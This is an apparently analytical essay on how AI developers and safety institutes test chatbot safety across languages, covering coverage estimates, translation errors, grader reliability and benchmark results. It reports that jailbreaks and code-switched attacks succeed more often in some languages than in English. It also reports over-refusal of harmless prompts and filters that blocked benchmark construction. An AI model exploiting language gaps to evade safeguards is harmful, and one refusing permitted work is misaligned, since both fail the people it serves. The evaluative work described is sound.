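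The jailbreak tests might also cover languages that OpenAI did not plan to test. OpenAI uses attacker models that write adversarial prompts about biology, violence and cyberattacks, and some of them adjust their tactics in response to the answers. One of these adaptive models might switch to Swahili and get past the safeguards. That would test Swahili only for misuse, and would not reveal poor advice to a Swahili speaker in a crisis.

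Yong and colleagues found that few developers' reports described multilingual safety work, so these two companies are not unusual. Anthropic is fairly open by comparison, because it names its seven languages. Outside pressure to do better seems weak. After Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 in November, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the new system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* under 37 headings, none of them about languages. He focuses on what is new in each card, so the omission may only mean that nothing about languages had changed.

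### From general ability to dangerous capabilities

Developers test general ability in far more languages than they test safety, and the more demanding safety tests have the narrowest coverage.

| Test | Languages | Results by language |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 42 | Individually for low-resource languages, otherwise by group |
| General knowledge, Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 42 | No |
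| Single harmful and harmless prompts, Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 7 | Yes |
| Single harmful and harmless prompts, Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 7 | No |
| Multi-turn conversations, Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | None named | No |
| Refusals and jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | None named | No |
| Harder harmful and harmless prompts, Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | English | One language only |
| Weapons and advanced cyberattacks, industry-wide (Frontier Model Forum) | Mostly English | Varies |

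Global MMLU tests general knowledge in 42 languages. Anthropic sorts these into high-, mid- and low-resource groups, with 12 in the last: Amharic, Chichewa, Hausa, Igbo, Kyrgyz, Malagasy, Nepali, Shona, Sinhala, Somali, Swahili and Yoruba. Sonnet 4.6 scored 92.9% in English and averaged 83.8% in the low-resource group, with Igbo lowest at 76.7%. So Anthropic knew where the model was weakest at answering questions, and said it was working on the problem, but its standard harmful-request tests covered seven languages and included none of these 12.

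The difference has an innocent explanation. Adding Igbo to this exam takes almost no work, because the exam has an answer key and someone else had already translated it. A safety test needs a person or an automated grader to judge each answer in Igbo.

Developers can end up using a cheaper test of general language ability in place of a direct test of safety performance. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is a guardrail classifier that applies whatever written policy a customer gives it. To evaluate it in other languages, OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* uses a translated general-knowledge exam in 14 languages, on which the classifier did as well as the models it was built from. OpenAI acknowledges that this doesn't directly assess how well the model classifies content. A classifier that answers chemistry questions correctly in Hindi can probably read Hindi well, but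 it may still miss a Hindi euphemism for a drug or flag a harmless joke.

Anthropic ran its harder prompts for Sonnet 4.6, both harmful and harmless, only in English, which is the clearest example of what testing in a narrow range of languages can miss. It generated these prompts because models were getting nearly perfect scores on the standard ones. It disguised the intent of the harmful requests and added long justifications and academic framing to the harmless ones.

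The new, harder prompts exposed a fault that the seven-language test had missed. An earlier model, Sonnet 4.5, had refused only 0.08% of the standard harmless prompts, the best result of the five models compared, but it refused 8.50% of the harder ones. Anthropic attributed this to the model's tendency to refuse harmless questions that came with long, elaborate justifications. Sonnet 4.6 refused only 0.18% of the harder prompts.

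Anthropic could use its test to detect the problem and confirm the improvement for English speakers. Sonnet 4.5 may have been just as suspicious of a Korean pharmacology student who explained at length why she was asking about a poison, and she may have benefited from the same improvement. We can't tell from the published tests whether either happened. Korean was one of the seven languages, but counting it as "tested" would overstate how much anyone had checked.

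The Frontier Model Forum describes tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a well-defended network, as "especially concentrated in English". It gives good practical reasons why they are hard to extend to other languages. Each new language needs people who know both the language and a field such as virology. The prompts can themselves contain details that would help an attacker, so testers can't simply send them to a crowdwork site or an online translation service. Export-control law may also restrict who can see them. Testers therefore can't use the cheap methods that added Yoruba to an academic benchmark.

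Beyond refusals, the Frontier Model Forum wants these tests to measure uplift, which is how much further someone gets with the model than without it. That requires a baseline, which depends on the language. Someone who reads only Amharic will presumably find less technical material online than someone who reads English, so the same answer could give them more uplift. The Forum recommends building separate baselines from web searches in each target language.

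Still, there is a reasonable case for testing dangerous capabilities mainly in English. Models tend to do best in English, so their English results should be close to the most they can do. A model that can't design a working exploit when asked in English is unlikely to manage it in Telugu. The Frontier Model Forum objects that some technical knowledge is mainly available in other languages, so English tests may understate what a model can provide. That seems a smaller concern for a model answering from memory than for one that searches the web, because models can often use what they learned in one language to answer in another.

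The case for testing only in English is much weaker for safeguards than for capabilities. The language of a request may barely affect how well a model can help with a cyberattack, but it could greatly affect whether a classifier recognises the request. The Frontier Model Forum points out that nobody yet knows whether weaker safety outside English comes from the model, the classifiers around it or both, and it wants developers to test the two separately. This is particularly important for Fable, which has the same underlying model as Mythos and relies on an extra layer of safeguards to keep the general public from using that model's most dangerous biological and cyber abilities. OpenAI has similar reasons to check its safeguards in other languages, because GPT-6 Astra is its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability under the company's own rules.

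It is becoming harder for developers to argue that models are too weak in most languages to be dangerous in them. In September, Fable 5.1 averaged 94.0% on Global MMLU across all 42 languages, according to Anthropic. Seven months earlier, Sonnet 4.6 had scored 92.9% in English alone.

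## Which languages people use with AI, compared with what is tested

Whether seven test languages are enough depends on which languages people write in. Developers can look that up in their own records, but everyone else has to estimate it. In *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that a handful of developers hold the data on real conversations. Outside researchers can use whatever developers publish, or public collections of chats, which lean towards casual use. Anthropic has also tried letting three outside groups design their own studies while it collected the aggregate data for them. A study of this kind could measure what share of Claude's users write in each language.

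### Twenty common languages, seven tested

The clearest comparison comes from two documents Anthropic published seven weeks apart in 2026. *Claude’s values across models and languages*, a July study, sampled conversations in the 20 languages people use most on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site. It mentions eight of them: Arabic, Chinese, Dutch, English, Hindi, Indonesian, Portuguese and Russian. In September, Anthropic published single-prompt safety results for Fable 5.1 in seven languages, which did not include Portuguese, Indonesian or Dutch.

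The tests must leave out more than those three languages. Even if all seven tested languages are in the top 20, which is likely, the other 13 are untested.

None of the 13 languages can be very rare on the site. The researchers sampled roughly 5,000 conversations in each language for each of three models, so even the twentieth language had about 15,000. All of these conversations took place within two weeks in May, and in each one someone asked for something subjective, such as advice on whether to take a new job, according to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, a news report on the study.

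Because the researchers sampled every language equally, their data can't show how much people use each one. The 13 untested languages might account for 5% of Claude's users or 40%. People also use Claude in many less-used languages beyond the top 20. In December 2025, Anthropic invited Claude users to talk with an AI interviewer for *What 81,000 people want from AI*, and people from 159 countries took part in 70 languages. Some of those languages may have had only a few participants.

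The July study also gives some reason to expect behaviour to differ between languages. A Claude model labelled each conversation for 339 values, such as honesty or encouragement, and the researchers reduced these to four axes. They controlled for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed. The axis most closely related to safety runs from deference (accommodating what someone wants) to caution (guarding against possible harm). Anthropic found that Claude was most deferential in Arabic and most cautious in English.

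Deference in everyday conversation doesn't seem to predict compliance with plainly harmful requests. In Anthropic's refusal tests, Opus 4.6, one of the three models in the study, had given fewer harmful answers in Arabic than in English. The four axes capture only about 15% of the variation that remained after the controls. The Decoder points out that Sonnet 4.6, which did the labelling, was also one of the models under study. Anthropic checked the labels for language bias using 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but couldn't rule it out.

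The languages differed more on another axis, from warmth to rigour, and this may be the more worrying result. Claude expressed the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic, often by affirming a user's ideas, and the most rigour in English and Russian, where it challenged assumptions and asked for evidence. In Anthropic's example, a business plan gets a kinder reception in Hindi than in Russian. Affirmation could do more damage if the user plans to stop taking a prescribed medicine, and a test that counts refusals would probably miss it. Anthropic doesn't yet know how much of the variation is desirable, since languages have different conversational norms. It suggests measuring these differences before and after a model's release, which would give it at least some information about languages that its refusal tests omit.

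### Why countries are a poor guide to languages

Developers publish more about where their users live than about what languages they write in. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) cites OpenAI's report that ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users by mid-2025 and was growing fastest in low- and middle-income countries, and Anthropic's finding that use of Claude is heavily concentrated in rich ones. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) reports that Microsoft's AI Economy Institute found adoption grew twice as fast in the Global North as in the Global South in the second half of 2025. OpenAI's and Microsoft's findings may conflict less than they seem to, because a country with few users can increase that number by a large percentage while adding only a small share of its population.

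Converting country figures into language figures by assigning each country its main language can produce large errors, as India and Australia show. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to share their complete ChatGPT histories, which contained 202,590 conversations. Among the Indian participants, 88.6% of the conversations that asked ChatGPT to carry out a task were in English. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) analysed Australian conversations from WildChat, a public collection from a research site that offered free access to ChatGPT, and found that only 60.7% were in English.

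Neither sample represents its country. The Indian participants did paid tasks on the crowdwork site Clickworker, so they were more comfortable online, and probably in English, than most Indians. WildChat's users reached ChatGPT in an unusual way, and some may have used connections that made them falsely appear to be in Australia. Still, assuming Hindi for the Indian sample and English for the Australian one would have mislabelled most of the Indian task requests and well over a third of the Australian conversations.

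Bilingual users pose a further problem because they can mix two languages in one message. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), which describes a separate joint exercise in which the safety institutes tested AI agents, estimates that about 600 million people speak Hindi as a first or second language. Hindi speakers commonly mix English into conversation, and often keep English words unchanged or spell them phonetically in Hindi script. The exercise's translators did the same, and kept the name of the phone company Airtel in Latin letters.

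People also type Hindi and Urdu entirely in Latin letters, and the language-detection software that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used often misidentifies this text. They therefore recorded only whether a conversation in India, Nigeria or Pakistan was in English. A test suite with prompts in Hindi script would count as covering Hindi, even if many of the people it is meant to represent never type in that script.

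The third problem is that people may switch to English because the chatbot works better in it. Daepp and Slaughter studied this using Microsoft's Bing Copilot records from April to September 2024. They sampled up to 250 regular users from each of 227 countries and territories, and compared the share who wrote mainly in English with estimates of the share of the population who know English. The share of users was generally lower than the share of the population in Europe and the Americas, but tended to be higher in Africa, Asia and Oceania.

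Some of those users were presumably bilingual and chose English, but the data would look the same if people who don't speak English had stayed away from the chatbot. The difference matters for protection. A Yoruba speaker who writes in English gets whatever benefit English testing brings, at least for requests that don't depend on local knowledge, while one who has stayed away will start using the chatbot later and may write in Yoruba.

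### What public chats add

Older public collections of AI conversations record language directly, but they reflect how enthusiasts use AI. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) examined 600 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a 2023 collection from a research site where people tried out and compared models. English accounted for 76.3% of the conversations, compared with an estimated 25.9% of internet users. Chinese accounted for 1.8%, compared with 19.4% of users. Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian each appeared once, although their speakers together make up about 14% of internet users.

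*ShareChat* (2025) is more recent and covers five chatbot platforms. Of its 142,808 conversations, 61.8% are in English and 18.0% in Japanese, and no other language reaches 3%. Japanese speakers almost certainly don't account for 18% of chatbot use worldwide, so the figure probably reflects who shares their chats online. Both collections also count conversations rather than people, which gives heavy users more weight.

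### Estimating user-weighted coverage

A test's user-weighted coverage is the sum of the user shares of its languages. If 50% of a chatbot's users write in English, 20% in Spanish and 5% in Hindi, a test in English and Hindi covers 55% of users. Without a developer's own user shares, the best one can do is try different substitutes and see how much the coverage changes. The table uses the internet-user estimates from *Whose Facts Count?* and the conversation shares from *ShareChat*.

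| Test | Coverage by internet users | Coverage by ShareChat conversations |
|---|---|---|
| English-only suites, such as HarmBench | 26% | 62% |
| AILuminate, text version | At least 45% | 62 to 68% |
| Safety institutes' joint exercise (10 languages) | At least 45% | At least 80% |
| Anthropic's single-prompt tests (7 languages) | At least 55% | 62 to 80% |

In these figures, each person or conversation counts under one language, and each language counts as either fully covered or not covered, so AILuminate's limited coverage of Chinese counts as full coverage. Prompts in Mandarin count as covering everyone listed under "Chinese". The first column adds up only English, Chinese, Arabic and Hindi, so its last three entries are minimums. The ranges in the second column follow from the 3% ceiling on languages other than English and Japanese.

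Coverage depends as much on the choice of data as on the choice of suite. An English-only suite covers about a quarter of users by the internet figures and more than three-fifths by ShareChat's public chats. For a chatbot used worldwide, the true share is probably in between, because the internet figures ignore people who switch to English and the public chats over-represent those who already use it. The choice of data could also change how the multilingual tests rank. By ShareChat's figures, the joint exercise covers more than Anthropic's tests do, entirely because it includes Japanese. By internet users, Arabic and Hindi, which the joint exercise lacks, add ten points to Anthropic's coverage and could reverse the order.

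Most Chinese speakers live in mainland China, where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, so they should hardly count as potential Claude users. Leaving Chinese out of both the tested group and the total lowers the minimum for Anthropic's tests from 55% to about 45%.

Spanish is probably the largest omission. *Whose Facts Count?* puts Chinese, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian together at about 41% of internet users, which leaves roughly 7% for Spanish. Adding Spanish would raise the coverage of any test in the table by about seven points, more than Arabic or Hindi contributes.

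### What high coverage can hide

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users who write in three languages, A, B and C, and each user makes one risky request. The developer tests the chatbot in A and B but not in C.

| Language | Users | Tested | Harmful response rate | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 million | Yes | 1% | 600,000 |
| B | 30 million | Yes | 2% | 600,000 |
| C | 10 million | No | 8% | 800,000 |

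User-weighted coverage is 90%, but speakers of C, the other tenth of users, receive 40% of the harmful answers. The true rate of harmful answers is 2%. If the developer weights its results by users, it reports a rate of 1.33%, or 1.2 million harmful answers from 90 million requests. If it gives A and B equal weight, as Anthropic appears to do with its languages, it reports 1.5%, which is closer to the true rate only by chance.

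The true rate is the tested rate multiplied by the coverage, plus the untested rate multiplied by the remaining share. With 90% coverage and a tested rate of 1.33%, the true rate could be anywhere from 1.2%, if C had no failures, to 11.2%, if every risky request in C drew a harmful answer. Coverage therefore limits how far the overall rate can differ from the reported one, but the failure rate for speakers of C could still be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

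A successful fix can make the distribution of harmful answers more unequal. Suppose the developer halves the harmful response rates in A and B, and nothing changes in C. The reported rate falls by half, to 0.67%, but the true rate falls only from 2% to 1.4%. Speakers of C now receive 57% of the harmful answers. They are no worse off than before, and they would benefit if the fix carried over to C, but the developer's test results would be the same either way.

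The example assumes that speakers of every language make risky requests equally often. That is unlikely, and the donated ChatGPT histories suggest that ordinary usage shares may understate the need for testing outside English. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used a model to separate requests to carry out a task from conversations in which people mainly shared feelings, statements or reflections. English was less common in the second kind:

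| Country | English in task requests | English in expressive conversations |
|---|---|---|
| India | 88.6% | 68.7% |
| Nigeria | 96.2% | 85.4% |
| Pakistan | 86.7% | 73.9% |

For the Indian participants, the share of conversations outside English rose from 11.4% to 31.3% when they talked about their lives. Judging the need for Hindi testing by coding and essay requests would therefore underestimate how often people use another language in these personal conversations. Such conversations are also becoming more common, and by the end of the period, in early 2026, they made up roughly a fifth of the total in each country.

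Expressive conversations aren't necessarily risky, and many are about exams or religion. But one of the researchers read 100 expressive conversations from each country and found that nearly all contained both a disclosure and a request. One user listed their symptoms, then asked what a newly prescribed medicine did. A bad answer could hurt someone even though the user asked for nothing that a policy forbids.

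The size of the gap is less certain than the table suggests. In Brazil, where the researchers measured Portuguese instead of English, the share of Portuguese also fell, from 85.2% in task requests to 76.3% in expressive conversations. It is more likely that the software misidentifies the language of short, informal messages than that Brazilians switch out of Portuguese to talk about their feelings. The same error could inflate the gaps in the other three countries. The drop in English from 90.2% to 50.6% for casual greetings in Nigeria looks especially doubtful, because greetings give the software only a few words to classify.

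Most of the gap also comes from differences in topic. When Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compared expressive conversations with others on the same topic, the median difference was only 0.8 percentage points. In India, English accounted for about 68% of health conversations, whether expressive or not. This weakens the idea that people change language when they become emotional, but the case for testing in other languages remains, since nearly a third of health conversations among participants in India were apparently not in English.

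### Does low use lead to low priority?

Poor service, low use and weak testing could reinforce one another. If a chatbot works badly in Yoruba, few people will use it in Yoruba. The developer will then see little demand and give the language low priority, and the service will stay poor. Yoruba speakers who switch to English would make demand look even lower, because the records would show them only as English users.

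There is decent evidence that people use AI less in languages where models perform poorly. Daepp and Slaughter compared how often people used each language in Copilot with 15 models' scores on MMLU-ProX, a multilingual exam-style benchmark. Among languages other than English, use was low where the average score was below about 65, and above that it generally rose with the score. The five African languages averaged 41.3 and were almost absent from the conversations. Daepp and Slaughter also cite Misra and colleagues (2025), who found that adoption in countries where low-resource languages predominate was 20% lower than expected from income, demographics and internet access.

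The threshold at 65 may be partly an artefact of the sample. The study included at most 250 users from each country and 54,841 overall. If half of them wrote mainly in English, a language spoken in only one country could hardly exceed a hundredth of English use. Languages spoken in many countries, such as Spanish and French, don't face that limit. Daepp and Slaughter acknowledge that the sample doesn't represent overall use, and they don't mention reweighting it. Arabic is better evidence for their view, because its speakers could have come from more than 20 countries and it still had less than a hundredth of the use of English.

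The second step, from low use to low priority, has much less support. Anthropic chose the languages in its July study by how much people use them, so a little-used language could not have been included. Yong and colleagues observe that developers mostly do adversarial testing in languages they have fine-tuned for, which also fits if developers fine-tune for the languages with the most users. But Portuguese, Indonesian and Dutch are among the 20 most used languages on Claude.ai and still aren't in Anthropic's single-prompt tests. Anthropic now tests in Arabic, even though it was rare in Copilot in 2024. The loop may operate for languages like Yoruba, but it can't explain the full selection of test languages.

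The Copilot data are also more than two years old, and models have since become much better in most languages. Daepp and Slaughter suggest using the release of an improved model as a natural experiment to see whether people start writing in their own language once the model handles it well. They also warn that wider access could expose more people to harm if safety differs between languages. If the invented chatbot became better at understanding C and the number of C speakers using it tripled to 30 million, while its safety in each language stayed the same, coverage would fall from 90% to 75%. The true harmful response rate would rise from 2% to 3%, but the tests in A and B would still show 1.33%.

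## How tests in other languages are built and scored, and what they miss

The coverage estimates above count a language as tested if a suite includes it at all. But a suite can include a language and still reveal little about the risks its speakers face. Someone has to write or translate the prompts, decide which harms to ask about, pick a variety of the language, grade the answers and combine the grades into a score. A mistake at any of these steps can hide failures, and some mistakes make a model appear to fail when it hasn't.

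Mustafa and Wu give the broadest view of how well researchers handle these steps. They reviewed 37 benchmarks published between 2019 and 2026, 27 of them for safety and 10 for general ability, and scored each from 0 to 2 on up to nine dimensions:

- **Language:** whether speakers wrote the material, whether it includes dialects and code-switching, and how its makers dealt with scarce data.
- **Culture:** whether the makers adapted the content, used local categories of harm and involved speakers.
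- **Reporting and use:** whether they gave results by language, measured over-refusal and built something that suits systems in real use.

No benchmark scored more than 14 out of a possible 18.

Only 7 of the 27 safety benchmarks focus on low-resource languages, compared with 9 of the 10 ability benchmarks. Part of this gap probably comes from how Mustafa and Wu selected the benchmarks, because they included the ability benchmarks as methodological reference points. Still, the ability benchmarks show that researchers can collect native material in these languages when they try.

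The scores are rough. One rater scored all 37 benchmarks, and a second rescored 12 of them without seeing the first rater's scores. The two raters gave identical scores 51% of the time and came within a point of each other 92% of the time, for a weighted kappa of 0.43, which is moderate agreement. They then tightened the definitions and revised some scores, but nobody independently rescored the full set. A one-point difference between two benchmarks therefore means little, though the averages are probably more reliable.

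### Writing and translating the prompts

Translation can change the request in a prompt. Vij and colleagues report that in the safety institutes' joint exercise, an English prompt about forging handwriting became a Malay prompt about copying it, which sounds innocent. Some of the Telugu prompts were translated from Japanese by way of English. One was a question about whether a named pupil at Bunkyo High School was Ainu, a member of an Indigenous people of Japan. The model declined to share private information, which looks safe, but it hadn't understood the question. It garbled the pupil's name and took the school for "Bank High School".

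Models' safeguards can make safety tests harder to build. ChatGPT refused to translate unsafe material for SafetyBench, a Chinese and English benchmark, or sometimes toned it down, so the researchers switched to Baidu's translator. For *IndoSafety* (2025), a benchmark for Indonesia, Azmi, Al Kautsar and colleagues wrote 321 prompts by hand and wanted a model to produce more like them. The filters on GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 blocked the sensitive ones, so the team had to use a less capable model.

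Errors like these probably make models look safer overall, since a softened or garbled request is easier to answer harmlessly. But they can also have the opposite effect. In another Malay prompt, "Hello" became "Helo", and the model refused to translate it into Spanish because it wasn't an English word. Careful revision removes most translation errors, as it did for the LinguaSafe benchmark, but even a perfect translation of an American prompt describes an American situation.

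Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025), in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, compared translated prompts with locally written ones in seven Southeast Asian languages and English. For the translated part, they took 600 items from three English benchmarks and had native speakers correct the machine translations. For the local part, native speakers chose 1,338 topics, such as festivals, taboos and public figures, and wrote a harmless and a harmful prompt about the same subject in both English and their own language. The results for GPT-4.1 look striking:

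| Prompts | Safe answers in English | Safe answers in Southeast Asian languages |
|---|---|---|
| From English benchmarks | 98.9% | 98.4% |
| Locally written | 86.7% | 81.8% |

A developer who used only the translated prompts would conclude that language hardly mattered and that GPT-4.1 was almost always safe. With local prompts, the model did 12 points worse even in English.

The rows aren't comparable because Tasawong and colleagues used different automatic graders. Llama Guard 3 graded the top row, a PolyGuard model graded the local prompts in English, and Gemma 3 graded those in the regional languages. When the researchers tested these graders on translated answers with known labels, Gemma 3 wrongly flagged 42% of the safe answers, compared with 7% for Llama Guard 3. Much of the apparent drop from 98.4% to 81.8% could therefore come from switching to a stricter grader.

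Their tests of guardrail classifiers are better evidence, because they compared the guards' verdicts with human labels. The guards performed well on the locally written prompts, where the intent was usually plain. They did much worse on another set, built from lists of things that people in each country should not do. Scored from 0 to 100 on how well they separated harmful answers from safe ones, the guards averaged about 21 points lower on this set than on the translated one. The drop was the same in English as in the regional languages, whereas switching from English to a regional language lowered scores by only about 6 points.

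This suggests that the guards mainly lacked knowledge of local norms. If so, an English test about Thai taboos would reveal more of the problem than a Thai translation of an American test. But part of the drop may reflect disagreement among people, because the researchers counted merely "sensitive" answers as harmful, and their annotators often disagreed about those. The 36-point fall in the guards' scores on prompts is misleading because the measure depends on the share of harmful items, which was 58% for the translated prompts but only 22% for the local ones. For answers, the shares were similar, at 42% and 38%.

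### Choosing the harms

Even native speakers can only write prompts about the harms a test includes. Most of the benchmarks Mustafa and Wu reviewed use categories from Western policy, sometimes with light edits. CultureGuard, for instance, replaces US social security numbers with Aadhaar, India's identity number, but keeps the original categories. The safety benchmarks averaged 0.81 out of 2 for local harm categories, and the two raters agreed more on this dimension than on any other.

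Azmi and colleagues made the same sort of edits, changing "DeShawn" to "Slamet" and pounds to kilograms, and then added seven types of harm specific to Indonesia. These cover ethnic groups and cultural practices, disputed history, Indonesian people and institutions, misuse of the state philosophy Pancasila, regional separatism, religion, and the supernatural. They account for 1,042 of the 2,514 prompts in the main set. SahabatAI, a model built for Indonesia, answered 25% to 45% of these prompts unsafely, depending on the language variety, and a suite without these categories would miss those failures. But the models did worst on misinformation, which ordinary suites already include, so adding local categories doesn't replace proper testing of the familiar ones.

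Local categories also depend on whose view of harm is used. Azmi and colleagues expect a model to refuse questions that invite it to advocate separatism, but some people in Papua might consider that refusal harmful. In Thailand, insulting the royal family is a crime but criticising it is not, and the annotators for SEA-SafeguardBench disagreed about whether criticism was safe. A single score that combines such disputed cases with fraud and violence would be hard to interpret. Separate scores would let readers decide which ones they care about.

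A prompt can also be harmful in one country and harmless in another. The joint exercise's Cantonese reviewers assessed answers from the standpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. They pointed out that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested for copyright violations, because the poem's Canadian copyright had expired in 2016.

### Choosing a variety of the language

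Of the 27 safety benchmarks, 18 made no allowance for dialect or code-switching, and the average score on this dimension, 0.44 out of 2, was the lowest of any. Agreement between the two raters was also among the lowest, with a kappa of 0.21, so the true count might be a few higher or lower. Gathering material from native speakers doesn't solve the problem by itself. AraSafe, an Arabic benchmark, collected prompts from speakers in eight countries, but about two-thirds of the contributors came from Egypt.

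Azmi and colleagues wrote the same 500 prompts in formal Indonesian, colloquial Indonesian and three other languages of Indonesia: Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers for five of the ten models they tested.

| Model | Formal Indonesian | Colloquial Indonesian | Javanese | Sundanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SahabatAI | 13.6 | 19.8 | 26.6 | 34.8 |
| SEA-LION v3 | 11.0 | 14.0 | 25.0 | 25.8 |
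| Sailor2 | 40.2 | 32.8 | 39.2 | 35.6 |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 10.0 | 11.0 | 11.6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 7.2 | 9.4 | 12.0 | 13.6 |

In this study, eight of the ten models did worse with colloquial Indonesian prompts than with formal ones, but the median difference was only about 2 points, and Sailor2 did better. Mustafa and Wu cite the study as showing substantially more unsafe answers in both colloquial Indonesian and the regional languages, which overstates the colloquial result. The gaps are larger in Javanese and Sundanese, especially for SahabatAI and SEA-LION, two models built for the region. A developer who tested either model only in colloquial Indonesian would have seen a small problem and missed a much bigger one for speakers of Sundanese.

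Azmi and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite formal Indonesian prompts in a colloquial style, and native speakers then corrected them. Because nobody wrote the colloquial prompts from scratch, real chat may differ more from formal Indonesian than these prompts do. GPT-4o also graded all the answers, including its own, which may have raised its scores.

Mixing languages within a sentence seems to matter more than informality. Mustafa and Wu describe CSRT, a benchmark on which code-switched attacks succeeded 46.7% more often than attacks in English alone. But CSRT's attacks can combine many languages in one sentence, and few people write like that. Its results for harmless queries may be more relevant to ordinary users. Filters that block statistically unusual text, on the theory that attacks tend to be unusual, blocked 87.1% of harmless queries in Bengali and 97.9% of harmless code-switched ones.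 Those filters would have received excellent scores on a test suite with only harmful prompts.

### The safety institutes' joint exercise

The joint exercise illustrates these problems together well because the institutes published detailed notes on each language. By February 2025, they had tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B). The 699 prompts covered jailbreaking (251), privacy (148), and intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime (100 each). Translating them into nine languages besides English produced over 6,000 new prompts.

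Human annotators judged an average of 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable, and 73.7% of the other's. Vij and colleagues don't say which model was which. Both models generally did slightly worse in other languages than in English, but the gap stayed within the 10 to 15% mentioned earlier. In French, the overall gap was about 1 point. In Cantonese, the reviewers found no significant difference from English in how often the models gave unacceptable answers.

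The gaps were much wider for jailbreaks. Attempts to override the model's instructions worked on one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English, and on the other model 33% of the time in Japanese and 23% in English. The reviewers also examined 127 attacks that succeeded in only Korean or only English, and 98 of them had succeeded in Korean. On privacy, by contrast, English did worse, scoring about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other.

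Cantonese had only 148 of the 699 prompts and Farsi had 248, and neither set included jailbreaks. Since jailbreaks were generally the weakest category, an overall figure for either language would probably look better than it should.

The models also often replied in another language. The table shows how often one model answered in English, where the reviewers gave a figure, and how often the LLM judge and the human annotators disagreed.

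| Language of the prompt | Judge and annotators disagreed | Answers in English from one model |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% | 62% (AILuminate prompts) |
| Telugu | 15.0% | Over 75% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% | – |
| Farsi | 8.9% | 35% |
| French | 8.3% | – |
| Korean | 6.7% | – |
| Cantonese | 5% or less | 50% |
| English, Kiswahili, Malay | 5% or less | – |

The model that answered half of the Cantonese prompts in English answered most of the others in Mandarin, and almost never replied fully in Cantonese. So the Cantonese results show how the model treats someone who writes in Cantonese, but they provide very little evidence about the safety of what it writes in Cantonese. In Telugu, the annotator marked many answers harmless because they were irrelevant to the question, although an irrelevant answer could harm a Telugu speaker asking for urgent medical advice.

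The exercise also used only one run per language, although the institutes first checked that repeated runs gave consistent results in English and Japanese. Several languages had only one annotator. Both models are old, and current ones would probably reply in the wrong language far less often, so the percentages are a poor guide to today's models. The grading problems the exercise uncovered may well persist, however.

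### Grading the answers

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the first public account of the exercise, reports that the automatic judge's results looked fairly similar across languages. Human reviewers then found discrepancies, especially in languages such as Telugu and Farsi. A developer who relied on the judge alone might have overestimated how well safety carried over from English.

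The disagreement rates in the table don't show how many harmful answers the judge missed, because they appear to include disagreements about whether an answer was a refusal. In French, the judge and the annotators agreed 97% of the time on whether an answer was acceptable, and most of their disagreements were about refusals. Mistaking a polite refusal for an ordinary safe answer does little damage.

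Only the Japanese chapter gives enough detail to separate the two. The two models gave 800 answers to the AILuminate prompts in Japanese. The annotators found 111 of them unacceptable, and the judge flagged 52 of these and no others. The judge therefore put the failure rate at 6.5%, compared with 13.9% by the human count. The judge and the annotators still agreed on 93% of the answers, because most of the answers were easy to accept. For a safety test, the share of harmful answers that a judge catches is more informative than its overall agreement with people.

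The judge's most common mistake was accepting harmful content because a warning preceded it. One Telugu prompt asked how to run a deepfake advertisement using a brand's spokesperson without permission. Both models refused the English version. Given the Telugu version, one replied in English with step-by-step instructions and a short section on ethics, and the judge accepted the answer because of that section.

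Low disagreement doesn't prove that a judge is good either. The exercise's examples list a brief warning followed by harmful content as unacceptable. But the Cantonese annotator accepted such an answer, about making fake videos of a public figure, because they thought the guidelines required it. If the annotator read the guidelines that way throughout, the judge and the annotator may have agreed in Cantonese partly because both made the same mistake.

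The judge also made different errors in different languages. In Farsi, it often missed refusals that came in the middle of an answer, where polite refusals tend to appear. In Kiswahili, it counted many more answers as refusals than the annotators did. A correction based on one language could therefore make the grades less accurate in another.

Human grades are imperfect. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed, and some changed their minds when they saw the same answer again. The annotators could also see the judge's verdict before grading, which probably made them agree with it more. Vij and colleagues attribute over 80% of the mismatches between English and the other languages to real differences in the answers, so most of the gap doesn't seem to come from stricter graders. But several languages had only one annotator, so nobody can rule out stricter grading in any one of them.

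### Averaging the scores

Averages can hide failures even when the grades are right. In the joint exercise, the overall gap between French and English was 1 point, but both models did 6 to 8 points better in French on one set of privacy prompts and 8 to 10 points better in English on jailbreaks. The overall figure therefore doesn't show French speakers how much worse the models handled jailbreaks in their language.

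Averaging across languages can hide much more, as it did with Vicuna's score in Bengali. The full set of harmlessness scores that Yong and colleagues reworked, each out of 100, covers four models from 2022 and 2023. The numbers are of historical interest only, but the arithmetic applies to any model:

| Model | Average | Worst-language score | Languages tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 85.6 | 62.6 (Bengali) | 10 |
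| PaLM 2 | 82.2 | 70.1 (Japanese) | 10 |
| Llama 2 | 77.5 | 63.5 (Hindi) | 8 |
| Vicuna | 69.3 | 18.4 (Bengali) | 10 |

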